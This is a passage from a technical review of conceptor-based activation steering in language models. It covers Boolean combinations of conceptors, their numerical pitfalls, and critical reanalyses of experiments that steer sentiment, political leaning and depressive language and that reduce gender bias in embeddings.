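| AND of the two conceptors, α = 0.2 | (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.26 |
| OR of the two conceptors, α = 0.2 | (3.9, 1.2, 1.2) | 0.30 |
| Vector fitted to the combined task, β = 2.3 | (19.8, 9.2, 9.2) | 0.46 |
| Conceptor fitted to the combined task, α = 0.2 | (2.4, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.60 |

AND introduces both tasks here. Its longest axis is (3, 1, 1), midway between the two sets and in the same direction as the averaged vector, so applying AND to the format adds a little of each task. AND does slightly better than averaging because it doesn't add more of the format. OR has the same longest axis. It does better than AND at this aperture but worse at α = 1, where the ratios are 0.09 for OR and 0.17 for AND. Neither operation can produce a ratio above 0.33, whereas examples of the combined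 task have a ratio of 0.67.

A different weakness of averaging two steering vectors is that they partly cancel if they point in partly opposite directions. Conceptors can't cancel in this way because they don't depend on sign. Summing the vectors instead of averaging them makes no difference once β has been tuned, since the sum and the mean point the same way.

The closest counterpart to averaging vectors is averaging the conceptors. Jaeger did this in his recurrent networks to blend stored signals, and he used negative weights to extrapolate beyond them. For A and B in the two-dimensional example, the average scales the second direction by 0.5, between 0.19 for AND and 0.81 for OR.

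NOT also differs from subtracting a vector. Subtraction pushes every activation towards the opposite of the behaviour, while multiplying by I − C, the NOT of conceptor C, shrinks the activation's components along the directions C captures, whether they are positive or negative. Later work uses NOT alone to suppress traits, and combines it with AND to separate a robot's successes from its failures.

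### Why AND needs more examples

The formula for AND contains A⁻¹ and B⁻¹, and a conceptor has an inverse only if it scales no direction by zero. The conceptors that Postmus and Abreu fitted to 100 prompts scale at least 3,996 of GPT-J's 4,096 directions by zero, so they have no inverse and the formula does not apply.

Jaeger anticipated this. He replaces every zero factor with a small number δ, applies the formula, and lets δ shrink to zero. The limit always exists, and he takes it as the general definition:

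A AND B = (P(A† + B† − I)P)†

† marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero factors of a matrix and leaves the zeros unchanged. P projects onto the directions that lie in both the span of A's examples and the span of B's.

The definition solves the mathematical problem, but in practice it can make A AND B zero. In a space of d dimensions, two subspaces of p and q dimensions with no special relation to each other share p + q − d dimensions, or none if that number is negative. For example, two planes through the origin in ordinary space share a line, since 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Two spans of 100 dimensions in GPT-J meet only at the origin, because 100 + 100 is far below 4,096, so P and A AND B are both zero. Each task would need about 2,050 prompts before the two spans had to share a dimension.

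The spans of two related tasks do have a special relation. For instance, both come close to the shared offset, but the exact definition requires more than closeness. Suppose each set extends in a single direction with a factor of 0.8, and the two directions form an angle. The last three columns give AND's factor along the line midway between the two directions.

| Angle | Squared cosine | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ → 0 |
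|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10° | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0 |

The two directions 10° apart are nearly the same in practice, yet the exact AND removes them. If δ is kept positive, the result depends heavily on its value.

This makes δ a separate setting, even if the user never chooses it. If a program inverts A and B directly, rounding errors turn the zero factors into tiny numbers, possibly negative, which act as δ. The resulting matrix can still favour nearly shared directions, but it may shrink the activation so much that the next layer's output is far larger.

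Substituting pseudoinverses into the short formula, without P, is worse. A direction that neither set uses gets a factor of −1, so the matrix flips it. A direction that one set uses with factor 0.8, and that is at right angles to the other set, gets a factor of 1/(1.25 − 1) = 4, so the matrix amplifies a direction that AND should remove. Jaeger recommends his general form whenever the conceptors are close to singular, with an explicit numerical tolerance for deciding which factors count as zero.

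OR and AND NOT don't have this problem. OR adds the second-moment matrices and doesn't need the inverse of either, so two sets of 100 prompts give a conceptor with up to 200 nonzero factors. In A AND NOT B, the complement I − B has no zero factors at a finite aperture, so the two terms share the whole span of A.

### Composite word tasks on GPT-J

Postmus and Abreu tested AND on three composite tasks, each combining two of the simpler functions. For example, a composite task could be to translate a word into French and then capitalize it. They fitted a conceptor to each function separately, combined the two with AND, and compared the result with the mean of the two functions' steering vectors. For reference, they also fitted a conceptor and a steering vector directly to examples of the composite task.

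AND was more accurate than the averaged vectors on all three composite tasks. It was more accurate than the directly fitted vector on only one of them, but neither of its conceptors was fitted to examples of the combination. An engineer who has such examples will therefore usually do better by fitting to them directly, even with plain vector addition. AND is mainly useful when none are available.

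The comparison replaces vectors with conceptors and also replaces averaging with AND. Conceptors already beat vectors on single word tasks, so a good part of AND's lead could come from using conceptors, whatever rule combines them. Combining the same two conceptors with OR, or averaging them, would show how much AND itself contributes. The made-up example gives some reason to expect OR to do about as well.

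The rank problem makes the result harder to interpret. If each conceptor came from 100 prompts, as in the single-task experiment, the exact AND would almost certainly be the zero matrix. It would replace the final activation with zeros, deleting everything the model had computed at that position, which seems unlikely to produce the right answer more often than steering vectors do. The matrix that worked was therefore probably an approximation of AND that keeps nearly shared directions, with a tolerance set by the numerical method. The accuracy is still real, but a repetition with another tolerance could give a different result.

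Three pairs are also very few. If AND and averaging were equally good, AND would win all three comparisons one time in eight.

### Measuring the overlap between two concepts

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that AND works only if the two concepts share structure, and they measure this in advance. They take the ten largest directions of each concept's activations as the columns of V_A and V_B, and compute

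overlap = ‖V_AᵀV_B‖² / 10

Overlap is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces, so it is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. It was about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning, 0.20 for political leaning and depression, and 0.34 for sentiment and depression. The order was the same in all three models, and it is plausible because sentiment and depression both concern mood.

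The 0.19 overlap between sentiment and political leaning is well above chance, though they call it near-orthogonal. Activations in the smaller Gemma model have 2,304 entries, and two random ten-dimensional subspaces would overlap by only about 0.004. Part of the excess may be unrelated to the concepts. Without mean-centring, the largest direction of each set is probably close to the shared offset, and one common direction out of ten contributes 0.10, about half of the overlap.

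Overlap is also a poor guide to whether the exact AND is nonzero. An overlap of 0.50 can mean that five of the ten directions coincide and five are at right angles, so AND keeps five directions. It can also mean that all ten pairs form angles of 45°, so the subspaces share no direction and the exact AND is zero. In these experiments each conceptor comes from 200 sentences, so two conceptors together span at most 400 of the 2,304 dimensions, and their subspaces generally meet only at the origin, whatever their overlap.

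NOT works better when concepts overlap less, because removing one then leaves more of the other in place. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues estimate that NOT applied to sentiment preserves at least 80% of the structure of both political leaning and depression. This fits the overlap of 0.19 for political leaning, but the overlap of 0.34 for depression implies about 66%. Both figures are also optimistic at a wide aperture, because at α = 10 the complement of the sentiment conceptor removes nearly the whole span of its 200 sentences, not just the ten largest directions.

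### Two concepts in multiple-choice questions

To test the operations on behaviour, the same researchers wrote 300 multiple-choice questions for each of two pairs of concepts. A typical question asks what the federal government's top priority should be. Each question has four answers in random order: one reflects both concepts, one only the first, one only the second, and one is neutral. The score is the probability that the smaller Gemma model assigns to each answer letter in a single forward pass. This method avoids grading free text, but it cannot detect damage to fluency.

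The overlap between political leaning and sentiment is 0.19, as given above. Views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights overlap more, at about 0.50, which is roughly what Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found between the two poles of a single concept. However, the 0.50 comes from layer 15 and the 0.19 does not. An appendix gives layer 15 values for both pairs, and the difference there is smaller, with 0.53 for abortion and LGBTQ rights and 0.28 for political leaning and sentiment.

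AND should raise the probability of the answer that reflects both concepts.

| Pair | Overlap | "Both", unsteered | "Both", with AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning and sentiment | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

It did so in each case, by 6 and 5 points. These shifts are small and don't support the claim that overlap governs AND, because the pair with little overlap gained slightly more. One result does favour the claim, since the share of questions on which the model actually picked the "both" answer did not rise for political leaning and sentiment.

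The other answers suggest that AND acted mainly as a conceptor for political leaning. The probability of the politics-only answer rose from 0.28 to 0.31, while that of the sentiment-only answer fell from 0.27 to 0.23. With the probability of the "both" answer added to each, the total rose from 0.54 to 0.63 for political leaning and from 0.53 to 0.55 for sentiment. An exact zero matrix would be unlikely to have this effect, so the experiment probably also used an approximate form of AND.

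AND NOT had clearer effects. It aimed at sentiment without politics in one pair, and at abortion without LGBTQ rights in the other.

| Answer | Unsteered | Target's conceptor alone | AND NOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Neutral (same pair) | 0.20 | – | 0.12 |
| Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| LGBTQ rights only | 0.31 | – | 0.22 |

Nearly all of the gain in sentiment depends on adding NOT, but the operation didn't make the model less political. The probability of the purely political answer stayed close to its unsteered level, and the probability that sentiment gained came mostly from the neutral answer.

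The abortion result looks more like real suppression, since the LGBTQ answer lost 9 points. But the abortion conceptor alone produced most of the gain for abortion, and NOT added 2 points. LGBTQ content overall may also have fallen by less than 9 points, because the "both" answer mentions LGBTQ rights too, and together with the neutral answer it held about half of the probability before and after steering.

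Measured by actual choices, AND NOT raised the share of sentiment-only answers from 27% to 36% and the share of abortion-only answers from 19% to 30%, gains of 27 and 33 questions out of 300. Chance typically moves a rate near 30% by 2.6 points, so shifts of this size would be convincing for a single setting chosen in advance. But Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report the best configuration of each method. If they selected it on the same 300 questions, the best of many settings could look several points better than it is. The 11-point gain in abortion-only answers is probably too large for selection to explain entirely.

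AND NOT does better than AND, as the algebra predicts for small samples. AND can use only the span the concepts share, which is probably empty, while AND NOT can use the target concept's whole span. This explains the pattern without appealing to overlap.

Neither pair included an additive combination. The methods under test were the unsteered model, each conceptor alone, AND, and AND NOT. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues write that single-direction methods cannot combine concepts in a principled way, but simple candidates exist. To ask for both concepts, one can add both vectors. To get concept A without concept B, one can remove from v_A its component along v_B:

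v = v_A − ((v_A · v_B)/(v_B · v_B)) v_B

With v_A = (4, 2) and v_B = (0, 3), this gives (4, 0), which pushes towards A without pushing along the direction of B. It removes one direction per concept, while NOT removes up to 200. That could be a disadvantage if B is spread over many directions, or an advantage if NOT removes much that is unrelated to B. They did not test OR on the questions either, although an answer that reflects two concepts presumably needs the directions of both.

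## Sentiment, political leaning and depressive language

Tests on single words and answer letters show little about how steering affects a whole answer. The main evidence on longer text comes from Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, who steered the two-billion and nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models as they wrote freely. They compared conceptors with two kinds of added vector on sentiment, political leaning and depressive language. Conceptors did clearly better on sentiment and, in the larger model, on political leaning. The other differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the main comparison left out the standard difference-in-means vector.

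### Fitting one conceptor to both poles

For each concept, the researchers used 100 pairs of opposing sentences. One sentiment pair is "I feel great today" and "I feel bad today", and one depression pair is "Nothing interests me" and "Everything interests me". They fitted a single two-sided conceptor to all 200 sentences, whereas Postmus and Abreu had fitted each conceptor to examples of one task.

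A two-sided conceptor can only steer toward more of the concept, not toward a chosen pole. That could be useful for making bland text more vivid.

The researchers' argument for pooling rests on their capture measurement: on the Gemma models, the top ten directions of the pooled sentiment activations contain at least 95% of the difference-in-means vector Δ, against about 10% for either pole alone. In a follow-up, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, show where the difference comes from. If one subtracts the pooled mean, the second-moment matrix of two equally large poles is

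R = ½(R₊ + R₋) + ¼ΔΔᵀ

where R₊ and R₋ are the covariance matrices of the poles around their own means. The last term stretches the set along Δ, so a large distance between the poles puts Δ among the top directions.

Measuring the positive sentences alone from the midpoint between the poles also produces that term without pooling, since their second-moment matrix is then R₊ + ¼ΔΔᵀ. In the made-up example, the cheerful activations measured from (10, 1) have eigenvalues 17 and 1, the same as the cheerful and gloomy activations pooled around their mean. The choice of origin may therefore matter more than which sentences are used.

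The follow-up tested this on new text by fitting the top 20 directions to all but one group of texts (for example, two of three kinds of review) and measuring how much of the held-out group's Δ they contained. Every fit used the same number of sentences. These percentages are from the smaller Gemma model.

| Concept | Both poles pooled | Positive pole, own mean subtracted | Positive pole, shared centre subtracted |
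|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 75.5 | 52.3 | 78.1 |
| Political stance | 51.7 | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| Depression | 69.8 | 51.1 | 70.6 |

With a shared centre, a conceptor fitted on one pole does about as well as one fitted on both. Across five models and three concepts, pooling the poles beat the positive pole alone in only 4 of 15 cases and the negative pole alone in 6. Computing the shared centre still requires examples of both poles, but the gap between 95% and 10% doesn't show that the conceptor must also be fitted on both.

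The 95% figure also overstates the method's performance because Δ came from the same sentences as the directions. On held-out groups, the pooled figure for sentiment fell to 75% in both Gemma models and to 43% in OLMo 3 7B.

The directions beyond Δ add little for telling the poles apart. Classifiers trained to predict a sentence's pole did better with a single direction derived from Δ than with 20 pooled directions in 25 of 30 cases. The additional directions preserve more of each sentence's activation, but some of what they preserve may be topic or wording.

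### Whether both poles get stronger

The follow-up also checked the central promise of a two-sided conceptor, that it strengthens each pole on its own examples. The researchers edited the activations of held-out sentences and read the result with a fixed linear classifier, without generating any text. The conceptor's edit was

h' = h + tC(h − c)

where c is the midpoint between the poles and t sets the size of the edit. Unlike replacement, this form leaves the original activation in place and adds a filtered copy of its distance from the midpoint. One alternative added Δ itself. Another amplified only the activation's component along Δ, again measured from the midpoint. All edits had the same typical size.

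| Edit | Change on positive sentences | Change on opposite sentences | Held-out fits in which both rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Δ | +0.294 | −0.294 | 0 of 60 |
| Amplifying along Δ | +0.134 | +0.145 | 38 of 60 |
| Two-sided conceptor, top 20 directions | +0.030 | +0.032 | 56 of 60 |

A positive number means that the classifier scored the sentence more strongly toward its own pole. Adding a fixed vector can't raise the numbers for both poles, because it changes a linear classifier's score by the same amount for every sentence. The conceptor raised both most reliably, but only by about a tenth as much as addition moved one pole. Most of the conceptor's edit is along directions that don't affect the classifier's score.

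Amplifying along Δ had more than four times the conceptor's effect and needed no matrix, but it failed more often. It raised both poles in all 25 fits where the distance between the poles accounted for at least half of the variance along Δ. In the other 35 fits, it raised both poles in 13, while the conceptor did so in 31. So a conceptor seems most useful for two-sided steering when the poles overlap heavily along Δ. A single direction is better for well-separated poles, provided that the edit depends on which side of the midpoint the activation is on.

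### Choosing a layer by quota

Engineers often choose which layer to steer by training a classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations and checking where it separates the concept best. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues proposed using the quota instead, which is the average of the conceptor's scaling factors. They could compute it for every layer in under 30 seconds.

To test the idea, they computed the quota at α = 10 for every layer of the two Gemma models and of Qwen 2.5 3B. They then trained probes on public datasets and scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The table gives the correlation between quota and AUC across the layers of each model.

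| Test data | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| TweetEval (tweets) | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Hyperpartisan News | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Reddit Depression | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Clinical Depression | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

For comparison, they also tried the share of variance in the top ten directions. It did better than the quota on four of the six datasets for the smaller Gemma model, but its correlations on Qwen never exceeded 0.30. A few directions dominate Qwen's activations, so the share stays close to 1 in every layer.

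The labels in the "clinical" dataset record whether a Reddit user posts in mental-health forums, not clinical diagnoses, so many posts with the depression label have nothing to do with depression. Probes reached an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.64 on this dataset. The researchers attribute the weak correlations to the flat curve, which they say leaves nothing to predict. That can't be the whole explanation, because the curve was just as flat on the other Reddit dataset, at 0.96 to 0.99, and the quota correlated with it at up to 0.96.

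There is a more basic problem with the aperture. At α = 10 the factors add up to between 189 and 198, depending on model and concept, when the maximum for 200 sentences is 200. What distinguishes one layer from another is therefore mostly how far the sum falls short of 200:

200 − tr(C) = Σ_j α⁻² / (λ_j + α⁻²)

where the sum runs over the 200 directions that the sentences span. With α⁻² = 0.01, a direction with λ = 100 contributes 0.0001 to the shortfall, one with λ = 1 contributes 0.01, and one with λ = 0.01 contributes 0.5. The quota at this aperture thus depends almost entirely on the smallest directions in the data, while the direction that separates positive from negative sentences barely affects it. (The published sums are averages over layers, so individual layers with small activations may be less saturated.)

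The smallest directions grow when all activations grow, and activations grow with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured a 1.5-fold increase in the typical size of the residual stream across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, and a 4.4-fold increase in Qwen3 8B, a newer relative of the Qwen model tested here. A 1.5-fold increase multiplies every λ by 2.25. For the smaller Gemma model, whose average shortfall for sentiment is 3.6, that alone would cut the shortfall to about 1.6. Probes also tend to improve after the first layers, and two quantities that both rise with depth will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

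The follow-up supports this. The average correlation over five models and six datasets was 0.79. It fell to 0.22 after Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues adjusted for depth and overall activation size, although it was still about 0.5 for the larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B. Probes at the layer with the highest quota had an average AUC 1.7 points lower than probes at the middle layer. The researchers no longer present the quota as a reliable rule for choosing layers to probe, and a good layer for probing is not necessarily a good layer for steering.

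The saturation also weakens the claim that depression is a more complex concept than sentiment. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues see a sign of this in the sum of the factors, which was lowest for sentiment and highest for depression in all three models of the first study. In the smaller Gemma model, the sums were 196.4 for sentiment, 197.3 for political leaning and 197.8 for depression. The depression sentences cover eight kinds of symptom, and a more varied set of sentences would produce the same small difference.

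### The added vectors and the scoring rule

The comparison on free text used two added vectors. One was the plain mean of all 200 activations. The other, which the paper labels "DiffMean", was this:

v = mean(both poles) − mean(random sentences)

The label usually refers to the difference between the poles. Here the first mean covers both poles, so the vector points towards text that expresses the concept, whether positive or negative. This is the kind of mean-centred vector that Jorgensen and colleagues proposed. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues altered the baseline because they wanted to steer towards sentiment in general, and the standard vector favours one pole. The change gives both methods the same goal, but the headline results therefore don't compare conceptors with the most widely used additive method.

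A test prompt counted as a win if the steered answer scored higher than the unsteered one "on the target dimension". The scores came from existing classifiers for sentiment and political bias, and from a regression that predicts scores on PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. The sentiment score is the probability of "positive" minus that of "negative", so a win on sentiment, read literally, would always mean a more positive answer, even to a negative prompt.

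The appendix test of the standard vector, from the earlier comparison with addition, shows that a win did not always mean a more positive answer. If it had, the vector towards positive sentiment should have done well on both positive and negative prompts, but it won on 64% of the positive ones and only 16% of the negative ones. Wins on negative prompts must therefore be answers that became more negative. The researchers never state this rule, but it also fits their description of the positive vector as suppressing the negative pole.

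Under this rule, a fixed vector that works perfectly will succeed on half the prompts and fail on the other half, for an overall score near 0.5. A fairer comparison, using the same figures, assumes that an engineer knows which pole to strengthen and adds the positive vector to positive prompts and the negative vector to negative ones. The scores for these two matching cases, 0.64 and 0.72, average 0.68, compared with the conceptor's overall score of 0.62. With only 25 prompts per pole, the standard error for each pole is about 0.1, so these data can't settle which method is better. But they provide no evidence that a conceptor beats the standard vector when the desired pole is known.

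Counting wins also treats a tiny rise in the score the same as a large one. In two hand-picked examples from the paper, steering made the answer more emotional, not simply more positive, which is what one would expect from a conceptor for sentiment in general. When asked whether humans should value sentiment or logic more, the unsteered model chose logic and the steered model chose sentiment. When asked what it loved most about its family, the unsteered model said it had none, and the steered model described a supportive one.

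### Results on free text

The researchers first searched for good settings on 50 prompts, 25 from each pole. At most layers of the smaller Gemma model, the best conceptor won on 70% to 82% of the prompts, while the best added vectors won on 50% to 62%.

Much of that gap could be due to chance. The standard error of a win ratio p on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), the formula that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies to test accuracy. For 50 prompts, it is about 0.07. Conceptors had 63 settings per layer and each added vector had 4. If no setting had any effect and their errors were independent, the best of 63 would score about 0.66 and the best of 4 about 0.57. The added vectors scored about as well as expected by chance. Most of the conceptor scores were higher than expected by chance, but by less than the raw gap.

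The paper's best evidence is a second test on 500 new prompts, 250 from each pole. It avoids this bias because lucky choices on the old prompts don't raise scores on new ones. The table compares the conceptor with whichever added vector did better, with the two scores treated as independent.

| Model | Concept | Conceptor | Better added vector | Gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
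| Gemma 2B | Sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2B | Political leaning | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2B | Depression | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 9B | Sentiment | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 9B | Political leaning | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 9B | Depression | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

A gap needs to be about twice its standard error, or 6 points here, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The sentiment gaps on both models and the political leaning gap on the larger model meet this threshold, but the other three gaps do not.

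Both methods answered the same prompts, so a paired analysis could be more sensitive. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends one in such cases, but it requires the result for each prompt, which the paper comparing the two methods does not report. For the gaps on the smaller model to pass a paired test, wins under the two methods would have to correlate at about 0.77 for political leaning and 0.58 for depression. That is possible but seems high for methods that change the text in different ways.

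On the smaller model, the conceptor's own effect is also doubtful outside sentiment. Its win ratios of 0.53 and 0.54 are within two standard errors of 0.50, roughly the score expected if steering changed the answers at random. The best conceptor setting for political leaning scored 0.74 in the sweep, so the apparent effect almost vanished on new prompts.

The larger test doesn't report results for the two poles separately, so it's unclear whether the conceptor strengthened both. In the appendix test, the conceptor won on 19 of 25 positive prompts and 12 of 25 negative ones, a difference of about two standard errors. A method that made most answers somewhat more positive could produce a similar pattern.

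### Degenerate output and the settings that mattered

In their introduction, the researchers say that conceptors produce far fewer degenerate outputs than added vectors, 13% against 58%. But this compares the lowest rate for a conceptor with the highest for an added vector, so it does not represent the full set of rates.

| Method | Degenerate settings |
|---|---|
| Adding the plain mean | 58% |
| Replacement by the conceptor's output | 38% |
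| Adding the mean-centred vector ("DiffMean") | 30% |
| Interpolation with the conceptor's output | 13% |

Replacement broke down more often than the better added vector. The search included 36 replacement settings and 27 interpolation settings at each layer. If the researchers ran each setting equally often, the overall breakdown rate for conceptors was about 27%, close to the 30% for the mean-centred vector.

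The degeneration rates also depend on which strengths the researchers tried. At a strength of 5, adding the plain mean makes the shared offset about six times as large as normal, so the text predictably collapses. Testing weaker strengths would have lowered the rate without changing the method. It would be fairer to compare degeneration at settings that steer equally well.

Interpolation was safer partly because it had a weaker effect. The researchers compared five design choices on the smaller Gemma model. For each option, they reported the median win ratio across all settings that used it. Their effect size is the probability that a random setting with one option beats a random setting with the other, minus the probability that it loses.

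| Choice | Options | Median, sentiment | Median, political leaning | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to apply the conceptor | Replacement / interpolation | 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.38 | 0.38 |
| When to steer | At every generated token / once | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Where to steer | Residual stream / attention output | 0.50 / 0.43 | 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Which tokens to steer | All / last only | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.14 |
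| Which activations to fit | Mean over tokens / last token | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.08 |

An effect size of 0.38 means that, ignoring ties, a random replacement setting scores higher than a random interpolation setting 69% of the time. So interpolation is more stable but also weaker, at least for typical settings. With careful tuning, the gap nearly closes for sentiment, where the best interpolation setting scored 0.80 and the best replacement setting 0.82. For political leaning, the best scores were 0.68 for interpolation and 0.74 for replacement.

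Every median in the table is close to 0.5 or below it, so a typical conceptor setting did not steer at all, and using the method may require a large search over settings. The researchers recommend steering the residual stream at all tokens and throughout generation. Steering the attention output produced the highest single score for both concepts, but the results were more sensitive to the other settings.

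### Multiple-choice questions about politics

A separate test on the smaller Gemma model used the same multiple-choice format as the two-concept tests. Each of its 300 political questions had one left-leaning answer, one right-leaning answer and two neutral ones.

The conceptor raised the average probability of the left-leaning answer from 0.64 to 0.80. The share of questions on which the model chose that answer rose from 70% to 84%. This increase is more than five standard errors, too large to attribute to a lucky choice of settings. Neutral choices fell from 8% to zero. Neither added vector had much effect.

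However, steering reduced the share of right-leaning answers from 22% to 16%, the remainder after 84% left-leaning and no neutral answers. On this test, the conceptor therefore strengthened the model's existing preference and weakened the opposite one, although it had been fitted equally to both.

With the sentence "You are a republican" before every question, the unsteered model was almost evenly split, and the conceptor then raised both sides.

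| Prompt | Answer chosen | Unsteered | With conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | Left | 70% | 84% |
| Question alone | Right | 22% | 16% |
| With "You are a republican" | Left | 50% | 54% |
| With "You are a republican" | Right | 44% | 46% |

In the second case, the left gained 11 questions and the right gained 6, all from neutral answers. Both results are consistent with a filter that removes neutral content and amplifies whatever political content the prompt evokes. An engineer could use such a filter to make a model take sides, but not to choose the side. The obvious tool for that would be a vector from right to left, or its reverse, which the researchers did not include in this test.

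### A later test with the standard vector

The follow-up added the standard difference-in-means vector to the comparison on free text. It covered five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, with 596 new inputs for each. A language model, GPT-6-Luna, compared each steered answer with the unsteered one and judged which expressed the input's own pole more strongly. It received each pair in both orders, with no indication of the steering method. Ties counted as failures to win.

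| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Instruction plus eight examples in the prompt | 75.1% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 74.4% |
| Conceptor, top direction only | 50.1% |
| Full conceptor | 47.1% |
| Adding the pooled mean | 14.4% |
| Adding the difference-in-means vector | 13.4% |
| Amplifying along Δ | 11.8% |

Both conceptors beat all three mean-based methods for every model, concept and pole, which is broader evidence than the first study offered. The full conceptor won on 55.5% of positive inputs and 47.2% of negative ones.

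But the win rates for addition are suspiciously low. A vector towards positive sentiment should at least win on positive inputs, yet it won on only 16.3% of them, hardly more than the 12.9% for negative ones. Most likely, the vector was too weak to change the answers noticeably, which would produce many ties. In the first study, the same kind of vector won on 64% of positive prompts in the smaller Gemma model. The comparison therefore probably understates what a well-tuned vector can do.

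The conceptors also had a new source of information. For the fitting activations, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used prompts with eight worked examples, each of which pairs an input with a response that expresses its pole more strongly. The activations at the end of such a prompt should encode an instruction, roughly "say this more strongly", much as activations in the word tasks encode "give the antonym". The conceptor then acted on the distance from the mean μ of these activations, and the researchers blended the result with the original:

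h' = (1 − β)h + β(μ + C(h − μ))

where β is a mixing weight. In any direction that C removes, this moves h towards μ. A conceptor with only one direction removes all the others, so most of its effect is to pull the activation towards the mean of prompts that demonstrate the task. It did slightly better than the full conceptor, which suggests that the pull matters more than the shape of the ellipsoid. The direct test would be to drop C and mix in the mean alone:

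h' = (1 − β)h + βμ

This was not among the methods they compared. Adding the pooled mean is different because it leaves the old activation at full strength.

Instructing the model to strengthen the feeling or opinion already present worked much better than any form of steering, except on inputs about well-being. There, the instruction won 50.2% of comparisons, the full conceptor 58.8% and the one-direction conceptor 61.4%. For these inputs, the model was also instructed to avoid advice, unrelated emotional extremes and new events, which may have lowered the instruction's win rate. The judge considered fluency only where it affected the meaning, so these results don't show whether the steered answers were as well written as the prompted ones.

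## Suppressing a trait, and what the fitted matrix contributes

Multiplying by the complement I − C shrinks the directions in which a set of examples is large, so it is the obvious conceptor to try for removing something. Researchers applied it to gender and racial bias in word and sentence representations years before anyone steered generated text with conceptors. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan apply it to personality traits in three chat models. They also test the same edit without the matrix, a control that the sentiment experiments lacked.

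### Earlier work on bias

Word vectors are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and they pick up stereotypes from the text they are trained on. In *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019) fitted a conceptor to the vectors of gendered words, such as pronouns or first names, and multiplied other word vectors by I − C. They measured bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether career words are more similar to male names and family words to female names. An effect size of 0 means no difference.

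In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the effect size for career and family was 1.78. Applying the complement of a conceptor fitted to pronouns cut it to 0.13, while deleting a single gender direction left it at 1.24. Scores on seven tests of word similarity stayed about the same or improved, except one, which fell five points.

The results depended heavily on the word list. For mathematics and the arts, the pronoun list barely changed GloVe's effect size (1.09 before, 1.04 after), while a longer list reversed it to −0.52. On BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, the pronoun list slightly increased the career effect, from 1.21 to 1.31. For science and the arts, combining three lists with OR changed the effect size from −0.91 to 0.97, producing a stereotype that the original vectors did not show.

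*Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc, 2022) disputes the conclusion that the method is unreliable on BERT. It attributes that result to poorly chosen words in the earlier experiment, and reports fixing errors in the experiment's code. The paper measures bias with SEAT, which extends WEAT to sentences. The table gives the average absolute effect size over six gender tests.

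| Model | Before | After I − C | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.620 | 0.311 | Tuned |
| GPT-2 | 0.285 | 0.095 | Tuned |
| BERT large | 0.332 | 0.207 | Default |
| GPT-2 large | 0.812 | 0.639 | Default |
| GPT-J | 0.940 | 0.833 | Default |

The tuned models improved most, but Yifei and colleagues tuned them by choosing the text collection and word list based on SEAT scores. With the same text collection and other word lists, BERT base mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.40. On GPT-J, the largest model and later the one used for the word tasks, the default settings removed only 11% of the measured bias.

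A rival method, INLP (iterative nullspace projection), trains a classifier to detect gender, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. It reached 0.204 on BERT. The main result in the complement's favour was on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, where the complement raised BERT's average by 1.77 points and INLP lowered it by 0.99.

Results were less favourable on an actual task, WinoBias, in which the model identifies which occupation a pronoun refers to in sentences that follow or contradict gender stereotypes. After the edit, the accuracy gap between male and female pronouns narrowed from 38.3 to 22.3 points, but the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences grew from 11.2 to 27.0. Yifei and colleagues call this an expected trade-off, but the model relied more on stereotypes than before, so it is hard to describe it as less biased. Building the complement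 into every layer of BERT and then continuing training lowered both gaps, to 17.0 and 4.1, but also lowered the GLUE score by 1.03 points.

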